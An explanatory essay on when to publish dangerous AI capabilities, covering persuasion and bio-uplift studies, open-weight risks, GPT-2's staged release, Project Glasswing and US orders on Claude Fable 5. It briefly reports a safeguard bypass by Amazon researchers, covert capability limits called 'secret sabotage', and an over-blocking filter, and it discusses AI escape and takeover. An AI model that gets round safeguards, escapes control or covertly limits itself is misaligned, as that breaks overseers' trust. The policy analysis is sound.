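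None of the obvious defences against AI persuasion works like a software patch. Debaters who were coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place were still less persuasive than it was. Earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. A company could slow its own chatbot or train it to be more accurate, but people running their own copy of a model could ignore both measures. The experiments did not test whether teaching audiences to resist persuasion would work. Knowledge may help a little, since the models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points instead of 7.0 among participants who already knew more about the issue.

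The shift caused by AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Participants had also agreed to paid conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, which few strangers on the internet would do. The results from Hackenburg and colleagues therefore support the claim that this weakness has no quick remedy, but not that a single conversation permanently changes people's minds. Whether repeated conversations have a lasting effect is still unknown.

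### What a laboratory trial found

Biology shows how hard it is to measure *uplift*, the extra ability a person gains from a tool or piece of information. The uplift looks large in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that tests in a physical laboratory have shown AI-written experimental plans to be feasible.

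*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work, as opposed to planning it. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The other had only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

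Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the difference could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but even this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

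Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, which made the trial much less sensitive. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. A later analysis combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence therefore fits a modest benefit, no benefit or a small disadvantage. Active Site, which ran the trial, interprets the results in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as giving some confidence that there was no large effect.

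A small benefit on each task could still matter. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera imagines a project with seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing all seven is about 0.8 per cent, and improving one step hardly changes it. But if the steps were independent and each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise to about 9 per cent. The trial showed no sign of such compounding. The estimated factor for the three core tasks together was 1.32, about the same as for one task, perhaps because the same few people tended to succeed at everything.

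### Whether later models would help more

The answer depends on why the novices failed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of the US Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a lack of skill, rather than of knowledge, as often the main barrier for untrained people. Participants in the larger trial seem to have had similar trouble. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment.

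But the models also often gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, makes the same point in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A better model could make fewer such errors, even if it could not improve anyone's manual skill.

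Novices may also learn to use the models better. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Hindustan Times reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent. The novices were evidently using only part of the models' ability.

The trial's upper estimate of 2.62 therefore applies to mid-2025 models and the people who used them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst risk from frontier models. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, so there is no good measurement of how much they would help a novice in a real laboratory. Higher test scores are a reason to expect more help, but the trial showed that such scores can greatly overstate how much a model helps.

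The study also left out parts of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly, turn a virus into a weapon or release it. Someone acting alone would face all these obstacles.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once weights are public, their developer can't withdraw them, and anyone with a copy can remove the built-in safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that licence terms forbidding harmful uses are often hard to enforce.

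This makes mistakes in testing more serious. If the laboratory trial had tested a model that a company was about to release, a reassuring result would have shown only what novices could do with it that summer. People could use the same weights years later with better tools and more experience. Özcan and colleagues also warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open releases are safe.

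Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, guesses that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. He puts COVID-19 deaths at 30 million and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 takes about 0.33 points or a deadlier pandemic. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many people would attempt an attack.

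Greenblatt still thinks the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the deaths. Outside researchers could study the weights directly and might learn how to prevent a more powerful AI system from escaping human control. He puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30 per cent, so even a small reduction matters a lot to his conclusion. Someone who considered a takeover much less likely could accept the rest of his reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion. He says the case for release would be weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. He does not campaign for such releases, and he thinks they would become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research.

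If nobody can recall a model, protection has to come from outside it. Greenblatt believes much better screening of DNA orders, including checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from amateurs, though not from models that help design new pathogens. Homeland Security Newswire notes that the United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Screening is more like a software patch than most biological defences are, because a limited number of suppliers can protect everyone else.

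### The case against secrecy

As with efficiency methods, secrecy does little good if others can easily rediscover the information. Software flaws are often easy to rediscover, but this is less true of discoveries that only a few laboratories could make. Shevlane and Dafoe add that many groups may be able to rebuild a model from a detailed paper even though very few could have had the original idea.

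A related argument for publishing is that another research group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. If ten groups each publish because the other nine probably will, the information comes out even if all ten would have preferred to keep it private. But the rule works less well when others don't follow it. If a group withholds a result and a rival publishes it a month later, the group has delayed misuse by only a month, and it has delayed defensive work as well. The rule is more convincing when researchers have some way to agree to withhold results.

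Companies often argue that only the *marginal risk* should count, meaning the danger added beyond what is already available. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), several biosecurity experts say chatbots gave them detailed information about turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm.

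The companies are right that the comparison should be with what people can already do, which is why the laboratory trial gave its control group internet access. But information can be public and still be hard to use. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that getting a complete answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. The computer-based tests support his view, while the laboratory trial gives the companies some support, at least for mid-2025 models.

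The baseline for comparison also changes with each release. Suppose ten successive releases each make an attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed. Each increase looks minor, but together they make success about 2.6 times as likely. A developer should therefore compare a release with what is available today, while a government also needs to watch the total increase since a fixed date. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and the next developer can then treat that model as part of what is already available.

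The strongest reason for openness may be that outsiders need information to build defences. Public code lets more people find and repair its flaws. Greenblatt makes a similar argument for open weights, because some safety experiments require full access to a model. Both arguments depend on publication giving defenders something they can use. Designing a filter for harmful answers may require examples of those answers, but people can stockpile protective masks without instructions for making a virus.

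### Reporting a danger without showing how to produce it

Researchers can often prove that a danger exists without giving others the means to cause it. Hackenburg and colleagues published their measurements, analysis code and 24 sample conversations. They withheld the other transcripts under an AI Security Institute policy, partly to protect personal data and partly because developers could use transcripts labelled with their effects on people's opinions to train more persuasive models. Readers can still check the main calculations, though they can't examine most of the conversations behind them.

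In 2023, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a broader case for sharing evaluations of what AI models can and cannot do. He was mainly concerned with language model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and with the risk that AI systems might escape human control. He wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, their results and descriptions of each agent's strengths and weaknesses, even though this could help developers build better agents or attract investment.

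Christiano's main reason for sharing information about capabilities was that much of the risk over the next few years would come from surprise. Companies and governments can prepare for an ability only if they know it exists or is likely to appear soon. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing this information were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

He also argued that holding back work on agents could make later progress more sudden, because developers who neglect easy improvements now may make them all at once when the underlying models are much more powerful. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later. This argument applies only to improvements that developers are likely to make eventually, so it gives no reason to publish a recipe for a harmful ability that nobody would otherwise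 develop.

Critics warned that if scores were published, laboratories might compete for the highest result on a test of dangerous abilities. One suggestion was to publish only the best score any model achieved on each task, without naming the model. Governments would still learn what was possible, and no company could advertise its score. But a hospital or software firm choosing a model would not learn which one was more dangerous.

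Even a warning that gives no details can do harm. Greenblatt worries that publicity about AI and biological weapons could give some people the idea of trying an attack. He published his article anyway because he thought public discussion was worth that risk, though he did not consider the choice obvious. A warning about an open-weight model carries another risk, because attackers can learn from it which files to keep.

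## Publishing in part, in stages or to selected people

Whoever makes a discovery can decide what to release, to whom and when, and each choice affects who gains a new ability. One kind of partial release is to report a danger without explaining how to reproduce it.

### What, to whom and when

Shevlane and Dafoe list the things AI researchers can choose to publish, from basic results to easy-to-use tools. The table adapts their list and adds who is likely to gain most from each.

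| Release | Users who gain most | Attackers who gain most |
|---|---|---|
| A result without the method | Governments and companies that need to prepare | Experts who now know that the goal is within reach |
| A detailed description of the method | Engineers with the time and chips to rebuild it | States and well-funded groups with similar engineers |
| Code | People who understand the method but could not have programmed it | Moderately skilled attackers |
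| Training data | Developers who have chips but lack good examples | Groups that want to teach an existing model a harmful skill |
| Weights | People who could not pay for the training | Anyone who can run the model and remove its safeguards |
| A ready-made tool | People without technical training | Beginners, unless the developer hosts the tool and can block them |

Publishing a method without code or weights may only delay its use by others, because people often recreate the missing parts. Researchers can also put extra work into defensive tools and publish those first. For example, someone who finds a weakness in a model server could release a program that operators can use to check their servers for it, and keep the working attack private.

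A release to selected people can protect many others. If a browser's maker gets early access to a model that finds vulnerabilities, everyone who installs the next update benefits. To use the model, attackers would have to steal access, lie about who they are or recruit someone inside the group. But defenders outside the group have to wait for its members to publish their repairs, and a small firm without access may have serious vulnerabilities in its own software.

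Delaying publication reduces harm only if somebody uses the time to prepare, since attackers will eventually have access too. Releasing a model in stages lets the developer watch how people use a weaker version before publishing a stronger one.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write text that could plausibly pass as human. The company held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

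Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then built and published their own version. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, so partial publication was, in their view, futile. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software vulnerabilities often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

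Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a similar model in full, he accepted the dangers but argued that researchers needed access to the models to guard against them. The team behind the fake-news model Grover published its code and data, sent the weights of the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights to everyone several months later.

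OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of the delayed release could take this as proof that the model had never been dangerous, and supporters could say that the delay had given people time to prepare. Nobody knows what an immediate release would have led to, so the episode can't show which side was right.

The students' replication proved less than they claimed. It showed that two skilled people with enough computing power could rebuild the model, but not that an ordinary fraudster could. Once the students published their version, however, a fraudster no longer needed to rebuild the model to use it.

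OpenAI's comparison with software also had a weakness, because a software company uses the delay to write a patch, but no patch could stop readers from believing fake text.

### Giving strong models to defenders first

A delay had a clearer use when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. In a test on faults in Firefox, the model produced working exploits 181 times, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts.

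Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could start repairing important software before similar models became common. These were a group of named launch partners and over 40 other organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), all of which had to meet its security requirements.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they considered high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 faults in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

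Organisations that could repair their own code gained most from the head start. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers by that date, and the maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Business customers using Anthropic's weaker Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 in three weeks. That total includes less serious faults, but Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own programs instead of waiting for volunteers.

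Carlini and colleagues could describe few of their findings because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of them. For several of the others, they published a *hash*, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it produces the same hash. A match would prove that Anthropic already had the finding in April, but not that the finding was as serious as the company claimed.

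OpenAI also gives selected defenders more access through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted security users. Under another initiative, Daybreak, a chosen group of researchers can use the specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to the technology news site Techzine. Daybreak includes Patch the Planet, the project in which Trail of Bits helps open-source maintainers. Participants include the maintainers of the programming languages Python and Go and of the data transfer tool cURL, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had been a prominent critic of the flood of AI-generated vulnerability reports.

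Critics worry about the people outside these programmes and about the motives of the companies that run them. The Atlantic Council warned AI laboratories not to treat open-source projects as testing grounds, or to use the faults they find there to win business contracts. Maintainers can receive many reports from a model that they can't use themselves. In June, the US government restricted access to the next version of the model by nationality, so a hospital in France could not get the same tools as one in Ohio, though both face the same attackers.

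The length of the head start depends on what counts as a comparable model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public after nine weeks, but with filters to block dangerous security tasks. By then OpenAI had GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Techzine described as comparable at finding vulnerabilities, but OpenAI also restricted access to it.

Open-weight models took longer. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* cites estimates by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. In July, it judged another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model about six months older. Counting from April, a lag of six to eight months would bring abilities like those of Mythos Preview to open-weight models between October and December. Hacktron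 found that the open-weight models it tested after the October PHP patch could not adapt exploits to new servers, which is consistent with this lag. However, CAISI's estimates concern general ability, not exploit writing.

Six to eight months is longer than the three to five months that Tuskira estimated a fix takes to get from a private report to users' machines. But in November Anthropic knew of no patch for 4,458 of its reports, so attackers will probably get comparable models before maintainers have fixed many of those faults.

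### How US export law treats publication

American export rules treat full publication more leniently than sharing with a few foreigners. According to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations, the rules do not apply to unclassified technology or software that people have made public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. Authors may also send a manuscript to foreign reviewers if they intend to publish it. The rules still apply to some encryption software and to files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

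A researcher can post a training method online without an export licence, but may need one to send the same method privately to three colleagues abroad if it is a controlled technology. A cautious, partial release can therefore carry more legal risk than publishing it to everyone.

The US government took the same approach when it tried to control model weights. A January 2025 rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but left out published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. It also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful open-weight model. A company that published its model's weights could therefore have removed controls on its rivals' models.

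The government never enforced that rule and formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in data centres around the world. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials had previously said export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The change affects who can train a powerful model, but people may still publish methods and weights.

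### The orders on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law against models that nobody could download. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for everyone, because it could not reliably check users' nationality. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

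The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

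On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users of a hosted model never receive its weights or code, and that officials had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That defence seems weaker, because the company had made only the model's answers available, not the model itself. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and the department lifted it a week later.

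The shutdown was possible because the model was hosted. In the middle of the same month, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with weights that anyone could download, and no government could have recalled those copies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have escaped export restrictions partly for this reason. In practice, US officials found it easiest to stop hosted releases, which were already the easiest to correct.

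### Open-source models under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from preparing the usual technical documentation if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and license the model so that people can use, change and share it. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data.

Developers lose this exemption if their model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold could miss a small model with one dangerous skill. Developers who lose the exemption must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. But they can do little about a copy on someone else's machine. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice therefore encourages developers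 of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards and clear documentation before release.

### Four publication decisions

If a developer finds that outsiders can take control of any server running a popular model-serving library, the developer should give companies that package the library a few days to prepare, then publish the repair, the affected versions and any protective settings. Until then, the developer should keep the repair out of the public code, because AI models can turn some code changes into exploits within hours. A leak or signs of an attack would be a reason to release the fix at once. Withholding the working exploit for a few weeks does operators little harm and makes an attack harder for beginners.

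The developer of a faster attention method should publish both the paper and the code immediately. The method gives no model a harmful skill, and small research groups benefit from code they could not have written. It also makes training cheaper for malicious groups. FlashAttention sped up training by between 15 per cent and about threefold, depending on the program it replaced. If the cost of a given capability is already falling sixfold a year, a speedup of that size lets a group with a fixed budget reach the capability about one to seven months sooner. But if tests showed that a method cut the whole cost of training a frontier model tenfold, and no other group was close to finding it, the developer should warn governments and other laboratories before releasing the code.

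Training large models on scattered consumer machines is the hardest case. Suppose 10,000 graphics cards each perform 5 × 10¹³ operations a second. Working without interruption, they would finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 7.6 months. If they spent nine-tenths of their time waiting for data from one another, it would take 6.3 years. A method that cut the waiting to half of their time would bring this down to about 15 months. The calculation ignores breakdowns and the cards' limited memory, but it shows how better communication between machines could make an impractical project possible.

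Universities could pool their machines this way, but if the method defeated monitoring, no patch would restore it. The kind of limit proposed in *Article VIII* is still only a draft, though, and other groups already publish similar research. Researchers should therefore publish in full any method that works only for small models. If a method works for models near the frontier, they should publish its measured performance, so that governments know what is possible, but hold back the code until outsiders have reviewed it. Meanwhile, they could give universities supervised access. They would have much less reason to wait if equivalent code were already public, and more reason to keep the code secret if a working monitoring system existed.

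The last case is a recipe that makes a model help with a severe attack. The finder should give it privately to the developers who can act on it, and publish only that the danger exists, its measured severity and advice for defenders. If the recipe works only on hosted models, the finder can publish more once every affected company has blocked it. If it works on downloaded weights, nobody can fix all the copies, so the finder should keep it private indefinitely.

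Anthropic is developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could help with such decisions. It would rate a method of bypassing safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily people can find it. The Amazon researchers' technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. Evidence that a method adds nothing to what weaker public models can do would justify publishing it. Evidence that attackers already share the method while defenders lack it might also justify publishing it.

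### Who should decide

In most of these cases the developer would judge its own release, and developers have commercial reasons for secrecy. A company that calls its best model too dangerous for the public also advertises how powerful the model is. Reddie warns that AI companies are becoming gatekeepers for important technology, although their incentives may not match the public's. Developers can also keep safeguards secret, and users can't challenge a limit they don't know about. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic withdrew covert limits on the model's abilities after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

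Developers can also publish too readily. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They want developers to show credible evidence that a model is safe before opening it, and they favor more openness for models that pose less risk.

Outsiders can partly distinguish caution from commercial secrecy by what a company discloses. A company with a real safety concern can publish its measurements, explain what would end the restriction and let independent experts test its claims. Anthropic did much of this with Mythos Preview. It published test results and said it would release such models once it had stronger safeguards, which it did within weeks. Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive, since Glasswing also brought it publicity and close ties to large customers. But a company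 that kept a faster attention method secret for "safety" would struggle to explain whom the secrecy protected.

Outside review is the most obvious remedy, and some already happens. Anthropic has promised selected US government bodies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the shutdown, found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the public learned of CAISI's verdict from Anthropic. Reviewers should publish their own findings, and the company under review should not be able to choose or dismiss its reviewers.

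Governments can also judge badly. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the June order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts. He cites a proposal by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to let governments block a frontier model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Such a law would have to state what level of risk justifies a ban and let the developer appeal.

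Reviewing every paper would delay thousands of harmless ones, and most fixes and efficiency methods don't need review. It makes more sense for recipes, the weights of the most capable models and large-scale training on scattered machines, where nobody can reverse a mistake. Even then, reviewers need a deadline and a duty to publish their reasons, because otherwise they could block a release indefinitely by not answering.
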